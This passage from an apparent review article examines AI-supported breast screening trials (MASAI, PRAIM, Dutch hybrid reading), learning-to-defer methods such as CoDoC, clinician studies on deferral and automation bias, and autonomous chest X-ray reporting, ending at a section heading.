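Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomised 105,934 women aged 40 to 80 to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two. Examinations the software failed to score had standard double reading.

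The radiologist could see the risk score from the start but first read the images without any marks. For scores of 8 to 10, the radiologist then switched on marks that highlighted suspicious areas, each with a score from 1 to 98. The riskiest 1% of examinations also carried a flag, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

A radiologist looked at every image, and only radiologists could clear or recall a woman. They could also refer a case to a consensus meeting, as in ordinary screening.

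Lång and colleagues let radiologists see the score early so that it would influence their reading. A radiologist who knows that cancer is very unlikely should recall fewer healthy women, and one who knows that it is fairly likely should search harder. The same kind of influence misled radiologists in the experiment with planted errors, so the design works only if the scores are accurate.

The scores were good at finding the examinations with cancer. The table shows the AI group among the first 80,000 women.

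| Risk score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Two radiologists read only about 7% of the examinations, but these contained 85% of the cancers found. The table leaves out any cancer that the radiologist missed. A single radiologist could easily miss one at scores of 1 to 7, where they have no marks to help, know that the risk is low and find one cancer in about 5,000 examinations.

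Radiologists often overrode the special flag. Of 490 women with flagged examinations, they recalled 189, and 136 of those had cancer. If they had recalled all 490, false alarms in the AI group could have risen from 617 to as many as 918.

### More cancers from fewer readings

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for the whole trial. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). There were 772 false alarms with AI and 765 without it. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, 61,248 compared with 109,692 in the comparison group.

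The time saved is probably less than 44%, because the second readings that the trial dropped were mostly of images with little to see. Lång and colleagues did not measure reading time, but they estimate that with AI, one radiologist would need 4.6 fewer months to read the mammograms of about 40,000 women, assuming 50 examinations an hour.

The trial tested the scores, marks and sorting together, so its results don't show which of them accounted for the extra cancers found. It also had no group in which two radiologists read every image with AI. The results therefore show that one reader with AI can replace two without it for most women, but they don't show whether a second reader would still help once the AI is in place.

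The same radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. If working with AI had made them worse at reading without it, as may have happened in the Polish colonoscopy study, the comparison would have overstated the AI's benefit. There is little sign of this, since the detection rate without AI was 5.0 per 1,000 women, about the same as in the screening programme before the trial.

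### Interval cancers

MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers diagnosed between a normal screening and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some of these cancers grew after the mammogram, and others were already there when the radiologist cleared it. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, so counting them was the best way to check whether the single readers were missing dangerous cancers.

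The trial had a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Because AI would save so much reading, the researchers accepted up to 20% more interval cancers. To pass, the trial had to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was below 1.20.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with standard double reading. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed the test for non-inferiority.

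The trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. There were 82 cases with AI-supported screening and 93 without, which Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes as 12% fewer. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, and if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time. At the unfavourable end of the interval, AI-supported screening would lead to about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

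The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 against 89), fewer were larger than 20 mm (38 against 48), and fewer had subtypes with a poorer outlook (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive only.

### Why sensitivity rose

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This may look like firmer proof that AI-supported screening misses fewer cancers, but it depends on how the trial calculated sensitivity:

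sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity is 338 / (338 + 82) with AI and 262 / (262 + 93) without it. It rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including cancers that would never have harmed anyone. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening.

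### Overdiagnosis

Including interval cancers, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Randomisation should have produced two groups with nearly the same amount of cancer, and chance would not usually produce a gap as large as 65. Many of the extra cancers must therefore be ones that AI-supported screening found early or that would never have caused symptoms.

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused harm. Doctors cannot tell which cancers are harmless, so some women have treatment they did not need. Gommers's dissertation puts the usual estimate at up to 10% of cancers found at screening.

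The types of cancer found in MASAI give mixed evidence. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Low-grade in situ cancers, the most likely to be harmless, did not increase (three in each group), while high-grade ones rose from 20 to 32. Radiologists also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, with AI and six without it. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, which usually grows slowly.

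*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, concludes that the extra cancers suggest benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This may well be right for most of them, but a fall in large or spreading cancers at later screenings would be better evidence. A fall in small cancers would be weaker evidence, because some of those found at later screenings may be harmless tumours that the first round missed.

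### One reading centre in Sweden

All MASAI readings took place at one centre in Malmö, with one version of the software and one make of mammography machine. Most of the 16 radiologists were very experienced, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. A country with fewer experienced radiologists might get worse results from single reading.

Radiologists in the MASAI trial recalled about 2% of women, whereas Gommers puts the US rate at roughly 10%. American radiologists also usually read alone, so sorting could not save them a second reading. AI might still help them find cancers, but the trial did not compare one reader with AI to one reader without it.

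The cut-off may need local adjustment. The developers had calibrated Transpara to give about a tenth of examinations a score of 10, but in Malmö only 7.2% received that score. If a different population or machine shifted the scores further, the software would send more or fewer women to a second reader even if no one changed the cut-off.

According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already started using AI-supported screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, calls getting started "a rather low bar", since it mainly involves connecting the software to existing systems. Lång and colleagues also say hospitals need to monitor the software's performance, which takes more work than installing it.

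### Germany's safety net

MASAI used the AI's score before the radiologist's decision, whereas the most important intervention in Germany's PRAIM study came after it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where two radiologists still read every examination. Radiologists could choose whether to use viewing software with AI made by Vara, a company where some of the researchers work.

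The software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal, and radiologists could see this tag before reading. It also had a feature that Eisemann and colleagues call the safety net, which used a separate threshold to pick out highly suspicious examinations but did not flag them at first. If a radiologist judged one of these examinations to be normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked. The radiologist then had to reconsider and accept or reject the alert.

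| Stage, among 260,739 women in the AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Software rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had judged it normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

The alert appeared in fewer than one in 100 examinations, and one in 11 alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, so they did not simply accept them. Only follow-up can show whether any of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer.

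Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers. That may overstate the number, because the other radiologist reading the same examination could have spotted some of them. The safety net probably still accounts for much of the benefit. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, and the adjusted detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

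This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Before adjustment, the detection rate was only about 8% higher with AI. The adjustment is reasonable and held up in several checks, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on it.

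Overdiagnosis is also a greater concern here than in MASAI. About 60% of the extra cancers (one per 1,000 women) were in situ, compared with less than a third in the Swedish trial. The increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance.

The "normal" tag may itself have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with the tag, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations the software had rated as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, since they typically spent 16 seconds on a tagged examination and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomised, so this could easily be wrong. Even if it is right, radiologists missed only about one extra cancer per 10,000 tagged examinations,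 while the safety net recovered up to eight per 10,000 women screened.

### Letting the AI decide when it is certain

Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues tested a bolder rule, which they call hybrid reading, on past Dutch mammograms. According to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), their AI gives each examination a cancer probability score and a measure of its own uncertainty. If the uncertainty is high, two radiologists read the examination, whatever its cancer score. If the uncertainty is low, the AI clears or recalls the woman by itself.

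The researchers chose the two thresholds using half of 41,469 examinations from Utrecht, much as learned-deferral systems such as CoDoC fit their rules to past cases. They tested the thresholds on the other half. Radiologists would still have read 61.9% of the examinations. The combined system would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for standard double reading, and recalled about the same number of women.

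The AI was much more reliable when it was certain. The chance that it scored a randomly chosen examination with cancer higher than one without was 96% among examinations it was certain about and 87% among those it was uncertain about. According to *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, an AI working alone on every examination would have had to recall 52.8 women per 1,000, more than twice the usual number, to find as many cancers as the radiologists.

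These results come from a simulation that used the radiologists' original decisions. Radiologists might behave differently if they saw only the uncertain cases. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that Verboom's team is planning a prospective study.

### Risk and uncertainty

A risk score shows how likely cancer is, while an uncertainty score shows how unsure the AI is about the answer. The measure that worked best in the Dutch study was entropy. If p is the AI's probability that the most suspicious area is cancer, then:

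uncertainty = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when p is 50% and falls towards 0 as p approaches 0% or 100%. At 2% it is 0.14, and at 95% it is 0.29. The AI is therefore fairly certain in both cases, but the risk is very different, so the two rules sort the same examination in nearly opposite ways.

| AI's assessment | Sorting by risk, as in MASAI | Sorting by uncertainty, as in the Dutch study |
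|---|---|---|
| Very probably normal | One radiologist | AI clears the woman |
| Could be either | Usually one radiologist | Two radiologists |
| Very probably cancer | Two radiologists | AI recalls the woman |

One woman in MASAI had a risk score of 10, so two radiologists read her mammogram. The software had marked a small mass and scored it 84 out of 98, and the mass proved to be an invasive cancer 5 mm across. Under the Dutch rule, an AI would have recalled her without a radiologist if its prediction had counted as certain.

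A 67-year-old woman in the Dutch study had a cancer score of 40 out of 100, which was too low for the AI to recall her. But the AI's uncertainty was 0.86, high enough for the hybrid rule to have sent her mammogram to two radiologists. Both original radiologists had wanted further tests, and she had invasive cancer. A rule that gave extra attention only to the highest scores could have missed her.

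In MASAI, examinations sent to two radiologists had about 70 times as many cancers per 1,000 as those sent to one. But in the Dutch study, cancer was about equally common in uncertain and certain examinations (8.6 and 9.8 per 1,000), because the certain ones included both the clearest cancers and the clearest normal images. A risk score is therefore a good guide to where a second radiologist should look for cancer, while an uncertainty score is a better guide to whether the AI can decide alone.

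Sorting by risk was a poor way to choose which examinations the AI could decide alone. When the Dutch researchers let the AI clear low-scoring examinations and sent the rest to radiologists, radiologists had to read 91.1% of them to keep the results similar to double reading. The comparison is slightly biased towards the uncertainty rule, because that rule also let the AI recall women. Those recalls could find cancers that radiologists had missed, whereas an AI that only clears women can miss cancers but cannot find extra ones.

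An uncertainty score cannot flag a mistake that the AI makes with confidence. In the Dutch test, a 52-year-old woman had a cancer score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57, low enough for the AI to clear her on its own. She had an in situ cancer, which the first of her two original radiologists had missed and the second had spotted. Of the cancers found at screening, it was the only one the hybrid rule would have missed because of a confident AI decision. However, one simulation at one screening unit is limited evidence of how often this would happen.

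The AI would also have made 19% of the recalls without a radiologist. Verboom suggests that radiologists could review these too, which would add only four or five examinations per 1,000. Having a radiologist read the mammograms of the women whom the AI clears would add far more work, since they make up more than a third of everyone screened. Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

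## CoDoC and algorithms that learn when to defer

The Dutch hybrid rule sent a mammogram to two radiologists whenever the AI was uncertain, without considering how well radiologists read that kind of image. An AI that is only 60% sure may still be more reliable than a clinician who gets such cases right half the time. Sending the case to the clinician then takes up the clinician's time and lowers accuracy. Accuracy also suffers when a fairly confident AI decides a case that a clinician would almost never get wrong. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, addresses both problems by estimating the clinician's chance of being right as well as the AI's.

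### The deferral rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved which rule makes the fewest errors. With a cost for the clinician's time, which they note is easy to add, the software should defer if:

clinician's chance of being right on this case − cost of asking ≥ AI's chance of being right on this case

A cost of 5 percentage points means the hospital wants a clinician's reading only if 20 readings would prevent at least one error. The table applies this cost to three invented patients with chest X-rays, and compares the result with a simple rule that defers whenever the AI's confidence is below 80%.

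| Patient | AI right | Clinician right | Threshold at 80% | Deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear lungs | 97% | 98% | AI decides | AI decides |
| B: faint shadow in badly scarred lungs | 60% | 55% | Clinician decides | AI decides |
| C: old scar that resembles a tumour | 85% | 96% | AI decides | Clinician decides |

Both rules send one patient to the clinician, but the threshold sends the wrong one. With 100 patients of each kind, the threshold would give 237 correct diagnoses and the deferral rule 253. The clinician does well on patient C because they can see the same scar on earlier X-rays, which the software does not have. Patient A stays with the AI because a gain of one point does not justify the clinician's time.

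Patient B also shows that the rule can only choose the better of two options, even when both are poor. The better option here still has a 40% chance of error, so a sensible hospital would order a CT scan instead.

Nobody knows these percentages in advance, so the software has to learn them from past cases for which the clinician's answer and the truth are both on record. Mozannar and Sontag do this by adding "ask the clinician" to the list of possible diagnoses. For each training case, the software spreads 100% of its probability over this longer list, and training adjusts it to make the following quantity as small as possible:

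loss = −log(probability on the true diagnosis) − k × log(probability on "ask the clinician")

Here k is 1 if the clinician was right on that case and 0 if not. The software can reduce its loss on any case by learning the diagnosis itself, but putting more probability on asking the clinician reduces the loss only if the clinician was right.

Training the AI and the deferral rule together lets the AI specialise. Mozannar and Sontag give an artificial example with two groups of patients, where the expert is always right about the larger group. A simple AI trained to do well on everyone fits neither group. If it is trained alongside the deferral rule, it can ignore the larger group and concentrate on the smaller one, where the expert needs help. They expect this advantage to be greatest when data are scarce or the AI is simple.

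### How CoDoC finds the scores at which to defer

A hospital that buys a diagnostic AI usually cannot retrain it, because the manufacturer and the regulator do not allow changes to the model. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) therefore built CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a separate deferral program that works with a finished AI. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* describes the program and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. Most of the team worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind.

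According to Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, CoDoC needs three facts about each past case: the AI's score from 0 to 1, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. It doesn't use the medical images. For British mammograms, the tuning data contained 60,755 past cases, including 1,198 with cancers confirmed by biopsy. The team used about a fifth of the cases to fit the deferral rule and the rest to choose between versions of it.

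The program then works out, for each possible score, whether the clinicians or the AI would do better. Below its own cut-off, the AI clears everybody. Deferring there helps the diseased patients whom clinicians would catch and harms the healthy ones whom they would wrongly flag:

gain from deferring = λ × (share of all diseased patients who have this score and whom clinicians catch) − (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy patients who have this score and whom clinicians flag)

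The hospital sets λ between 0 and 1 according to how much it values sensitivity over specificity. The AI flags every patient above the cut-off, so deferring to clinicians there helps when they would clear a healthy patient and hurts when they would miss a diseased one. CoDoC defers wherever the net gain from doing so is positive.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and scores from 0.3 to 0.4 are just below the cut-off. This band contains 4% of the women with cancer and 3% of the healthy women. If radiologists would recall half of those with cancer and 10% of the healthy women, the gain from deferring is 0.5 × 2% − 0.5 × 0.3%, or 0.85%, so CoDoC defers. Scores below 0.1 contain only 1% of the women with cancer but 60% of the healthy women. If radiologists would recall half of those with cancer and 3% of the healthy women, the gain is 0.5 × 0.5% − 0.5 × 1.8%, or −0.65%, so the AI decides alone. Usually, CoDoC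 sends cases with middling scores to clinicians and lets the AI decide those with low or high scores.

Cancers are rare, so a narrow band of scores may contain only one or two of them, and many different zones can look equally good on the tuning data. CoDoC therefore uses smoothing, so that each past case also counts a little towards neighbouring scores. Smoothing made almost no difference with plentiful tuning data, but it worked better than an unsmoothed search for thresholds when there were fewer than 1,000 cases.

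CoDoC is a restricted version of Mozannar and Sontag's rule because it uses only the AI's score to decide whether to defer on a new patient. It makes the same decision for any two patients with the same score, even if one has a condition that clinicians recognise at once.

### Retrospective results

The British test used past mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. At the same false-negative rate as double reading, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives and needed 66% fewer readings by clinicians. The table shows particular settings from the study, where the reduction in false positives is closer to 20%, probably because CoDoC also catches slightly more cancers there.

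| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading without AI | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one radiologist | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

The version that defers to double reading achieved complementarity because it did better than either the radiologists or the AI. Dvijotham and colleagues also describe the single-radiologist version as more accurate than double reading. That claim is harder to accept because, although this version raised fewer false alarms and saved nearly all of the work, it would have missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. The study's standard for "non-inferior" sensitivity allowed a drop of up to 5 percentage points, or about 21 cancers.

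CoDoC's deferrals also seem to reflect weaknesses in the AI that were not specified in advance. The AI was much worse than radiologists at clearing healthy women over 70, and CoDoC deferred more of these women even though it had no information about age, presumably because their scores fell more often in the deferral zone.

In a New York dataset with a different AI, CoDoC had a specificity of 90.9%, compared with 84.5% for single radiologists, and halved the number of readings. Sensitivity was 96.7% for both, but the test set seems to have contained only about 30 women with cancer, which would mean that CoDoC and the radiologists each missed one.

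Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on deciding who should have a laboratory sputum test for tuberculosis after a chest X-ray. They applied it to five commercial AI products, using records of 23,954 people at three centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the products, but required a radiologist to read the X-rays of about one in every three or four people.

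CoDoC brought no improvement for the two most accurate products. The researchers then checked whether a better rule might have helped by allowing up to ten separate deferral zones and fitting them to the test cases themselves, using the correct answers. Even this gained almost nothing. Any rule based on the score alone would have failed with these two products, though one that also used the image or the patient's history might have worked. A hospital could run the same check on its own past cases before paying radiologists to review an AI's output.

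These results all come from old records, and Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical". When CoDoC deferred a case, the researchers looked up the clinician's original decision. Nobody appears to have published a prospective test of CoDoC since, but simpler rules have been tested prospectively. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a prospective trial with 31,301 women in which AI reduced human readers' workload by 63.6% by removing low-risk examinations from their queue. That AI selected examinations by risk, as in MASAI, and did not estimate where radiologists do better.

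### Deferral with AI guidance

When CoDoC defers a case to a clinician, the clinician gets no help from the AI, and these cases tend to be the difficult ones. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) describes a system with a third option. It can leave the decision to the AI, to a radiologist working unaided, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's output, with the aim of showing that output only where it helps.

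The Oxford team tested this on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had already checked for 14 conditions, both with and without AI advice. Radiologists with AI advice were right 92.3% of the time, the AI alone 92.0% and radiologists alone 91.9%. Deferral with guidance was right 97.5% of the time and sent 38.2% of decisions to radiologists. Classic deferral, which chooses only between the AI and an unaided radiologist, was right 92.0% of the time, the same as the AI alone.

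An increase from 92.3% to 97.5% would remove two-thirds of the errors, but the dataset is small. It also had no single radiologist who had read every image, so the team pooled up to ten readers into one artificial expert, which is probably more consistent than the radiologist on duty. The team got similar results on two larger collections, but there they had to simulate the AI and the guided radiologists.

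The rule also did just as well when its only input was the name of the condition, so it needed no information about the individual patient. A fixed list assigning some conditions to the AI and others to radiologists would perform equally well, and a deferral rate of 38.2% is roughly what we would expect if five or six of the 14 conditions always went to radiologists. Such a list could be useful and would be easy to audit, but it does not identify hard cases, which is what learning to defer is supposed to do.

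It is also doubtful that the guidance produced the gain. Sun and colleagues designed their simulated data to resemble the real readings, and in these data the guided radiologist's accuracy fell between the AI's and the unaided radiologist's about nine times out of ten. In those cases the best choice is either the AI or the unaided radiologist, and classic deferral already offers both. Most of the improvement should therefore have been available without guidance. The classic version scored the same as the AI alone, which suggests that it learned to give the AI nearly every case. The researchers suspect that it had too little data to learn from. If so, its failure is poor evidence of whether guidance helps.

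### Clinicians who see only the deferred cases

Retrospective tests assume that clinicians would make the same decisions after deferral as they made in ordinary work. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients. Each worked through nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat the patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. They did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions, while the rest saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few right ones.

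For conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time when working alone and 50% when shown the AI's predictions. Withholding those predictions recovered part of the loss, so deferral did protect clinicians from bad advice. But clinicians who saw the deferral message left more patients untreated than they did with no AI at all, especially if they had never used AI at work. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a study of confidence scores in medical AI, concludes from this result that deferral moves errors instead of removing them.

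The clinicians had ticked a box to confirm they understood that the AI might still have rated a condition as likely when it showed no prediction. Some may have taken a missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. Others may have treated the conditions for which they saw a prediction and paid less attention to the rest. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), an earlier experiment on a wildlife conservation task, also found that telling people an AI had deferred changed their accuracy, and that telling them what it had predicted had a separate effect.

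Deferral also changes the mix of cases that clinicians see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) ran three deferral algorithms on chest X-rays. About 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the algorithms deferred a tenth of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. If the test images had the same mix as the training data, roughly one in seven X-rays sent to the radiologist would show a collapsed lung, compared with one in 31 without deferral.

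The same researchers then asked 226 people without special training to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Participants recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were. They seem to have expected a balanced set and become suspicious of giving the same answer repeatedly.

Radiologists know that disease is rare, so they may not make this mistake. In screening they have the opposite problem and miss cancers partly because they see so few. A set of deferred cases with more disease in it might make them more alert, or lead them to recall too many healthy patients. It is unclear from the galaxy study which would happen, though the study shows that a person's accuracy on an image can depend on the other images in the set. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling clinicians that deferred cases are not a typical sample.

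Leaving simple cases to the AI may also affect clinicians' skills over time. Jia and colleagues point out that clinicians learn on simple cases, and that those who rarely see a normal image may lose their sense of what normal looks like and start to overdiagnose. As in MASAI, the cases the AI handles are the quick ones, so CoDoC's 66% reduction in readings would save less than 66% of radiologists' time.

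### When patients or equipment change

A deferral zone is right only for the patients, machines and readers that produced its tuning data. If the AI's scores shifted at a new site, as they did in Malmö, patients would move in or out of the zone without anyone deciding to change it.

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested the British AI on women at an American screening centre, where it was clearly less accurate. CoDoC still improved on the centre's radiologists, raising either sensitivity by 6.9 points or specificity by 3.2 points, with 55% fewer readings. But the researchers had first retuned CoDoC on 8,783 local examinations, including 139 with cancer. The result therefore shows that retuning can work, but doesn't show that a deferral zone tuned at one site is safe at another. A change of radiologist seems to matter less, since CoDoC improved the sensitivity or specificity of every radiologist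 in the British test, including those whose readings were not used to tune it.

Retuning gets harder once a hospital depends on the system. CoDoC has to compare the AI with clinicians at every score, but clinicians no longer read the cases that the AI decides. A hospital could solve this by sending a random 5% of those cases to clinicians anyway, without identifying them. This would supply new comparisons, and clinicians could no longer assume that every case they read was difficult for the AI.

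### Confident answers with grave consequences

Jia and colleagues object that CoDoC lets a confident AI decide alone no matter how serious an error would be. Mozannar and Sontag's framework can in principle address this by giving each kind of error its own weight. The software then defers when the AI's expected harm is greater than the clinician's expected harm plus a penalty for asking the clinician.

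Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of being wrong about a biopsy, a pathologist has a 0.5% chance, and the pathologist's time for 100 biopsies counts as much as one minor error. If the possible error is minor, the expected harm per 100 biopsies is 1 for the AI and 1.5 for the pathologist, including time, so the AI should decide. If the error would be a missed cancer, which is 50 times as harmful, the figures are 50 and 26, so the pathologist should decide, even though the AI is equally confident in both cases. CoDoC cannot distinguish cases by severity in this way, because λ gives every missed cancer the same weight, whether it is slow-growing or aggressive.

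The calculation still depends on accurate probabilities, and it would understate the expected harm from an overconfident AI. Jia and colleagues therefore want AI developers and clinicians to turn the paper's wider list of factors, such as the patient's history, into delegation criteria before the system is used. Under these criteria, each case goes to the AI alone, to a clinician alone, or to a clinician who also sees the AI's output.

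The team's example is COBIx, an AI that classifies biopsies from the large bowel. A quality check first removes blurred slides and samples of the wrong tissue, which go to a pathologist. If COBIx then confidently classifies a biopsy as normal, the system checks the endoscopy report. If the endoscopist also saw a normal bowel, the AI can report the biopsy without a pathologist. If the endoscopist saw something abnormal, a pathologist reviews it. Biopsies that COBIx confidently classifies as abnormal go to a pathologist with the AI's output, in order of urgency. When COBIx's confidence is low, the pathologist reads the slide and can ask for the AI's prediction. Biopsies from transplant patients with suspected graft-versus-host disease, which COBIx has not learned to recognise, bypass the AI.

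The endoscopy check is the best part of this design. It uses evidence that COBIx does not have, so it can catch errors that the AI makes with complete confidence, which a rule based only on the AI's own score could not do.

The drawback of this workflow is that it would save pathologists less work. Large-bowel biopsies make up about 10% of a laboratory's tissue samples, and 30% to 40% of them are normal. Even if the AI reported every normal biopsy without a pathologist, pathologists would have only 3% to 4% fewer samples to read. Jia and colleagues propose the workflow but have not yet tested whether it is safe or saves time.

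### Pooled evidence on human–AI teams

Most research on human–AI teams has tested clinicians who see the AI's advice and then decide, rather than deferral. Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician and the AI less often than expected. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* gives figures for what appears to be the same analysis. Clinicians with AI did 7 percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately.

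Liu and colleagues also found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one worked first and then handed over to the other. This is further evidence against always making clinicians commit to an assessment before seeing the AI's output, although an average over 52 different studies does not show which order suits a particular task.

The medical reference service epocrates reports on a larger meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people and AI working together improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. People who are better at a task can presumably also tell when the AI's advice is bad. When the AI is better, they overrule it too often. This supports the idea of deferral, which is to give each case to whichever of the two is more likely to get it right.

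Reviews of language models reach similar conclusions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians using a model did not consistently outperform the model alone. In the three studies that measured time, using a model saved no time on average, though the estimate was very uncertain.

One reason for these disappointing results may be that clinicians count the same evidence twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse this mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of cancer, and a shadow on the X-ray raises it to 50%. The AI flags the same shadow. A radiologist who treats the flag as independent confirmation would raise the estimate to 90%, although the flag adds no new evidence. In this model, AI advice helps when the AI and the clinician rely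 on different evidence. When their evidence overlaps a lot, letting one of them decide alone is always better. When it overlaps moderately, advice from a weak AI does harm, but advice from a stronger one can help.

The model also implies that, as AI improves, using it alone will eventually become the best option unless clinicians get better at using its advice. Deferral without guidance avoids double counting because either the AI or the clinician makes the decision alone. But it loses the benefit of combining two opinions based on different evidence.

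Combining opinions by formula can work well. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which adding even one AI model's answer made groups of human diagnosticians substantially more accurate. The AIs and the humans made different mistakes, so each could make up for the other's. The most reliable diagnoses came from several people and several models together, which few clinics could arrange for every patient.

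*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025, most of which reported benefits from human–AI teams. But the studies usually measured performance on a single task over a short period, and seldom measured what happened to patients. The Kenyan trial found that diagnoses improved but found no clear effect on patients' recovery, so a gain of a few points in accuracy may not improve patients' health.

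## Cases closed by AI without a clinician

Jia and colleagues have only proposed that software report normal biopsies, but clinics in Lithuania already let an AI clear normal chest X-rays without making patients wait for a radiologist. The software, ChestLink, is made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit. HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* (2022) describes it as the first fully autonomous imaging AI with a CE mark, which allows a medical device to be sold in the European Economic Area.

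### How ChestLink closes an X-ray

ChestLink can close a case only if the patient is an adult who stood for a standard frontal X-ray. If it classifies the image as normal with high confidence, it issues a final report and no radiologist reads the X-ray. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* says that ChestLink leaves the report to the hospital's radiologist if there is the slightest suspicion of an abnormality. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* adds that these X-rays reach the radiologist in order of priority, with any of 75 possible findings marked on the image.

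ChestLink never diagnoses a disease by itself, whereas the Dutch hybrid rule for mammograms also let the AI recall women. A false alarm from ChestLink does little harm, because a radiologist would have read that X-ray anyway, but a wrong all-clear may go unnoticed for months. Oxipit has therefore tuned the software to clear very few abnormal X-rays, which means that most normal ones also go to a radiologist.

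### How many it closes and what it misses

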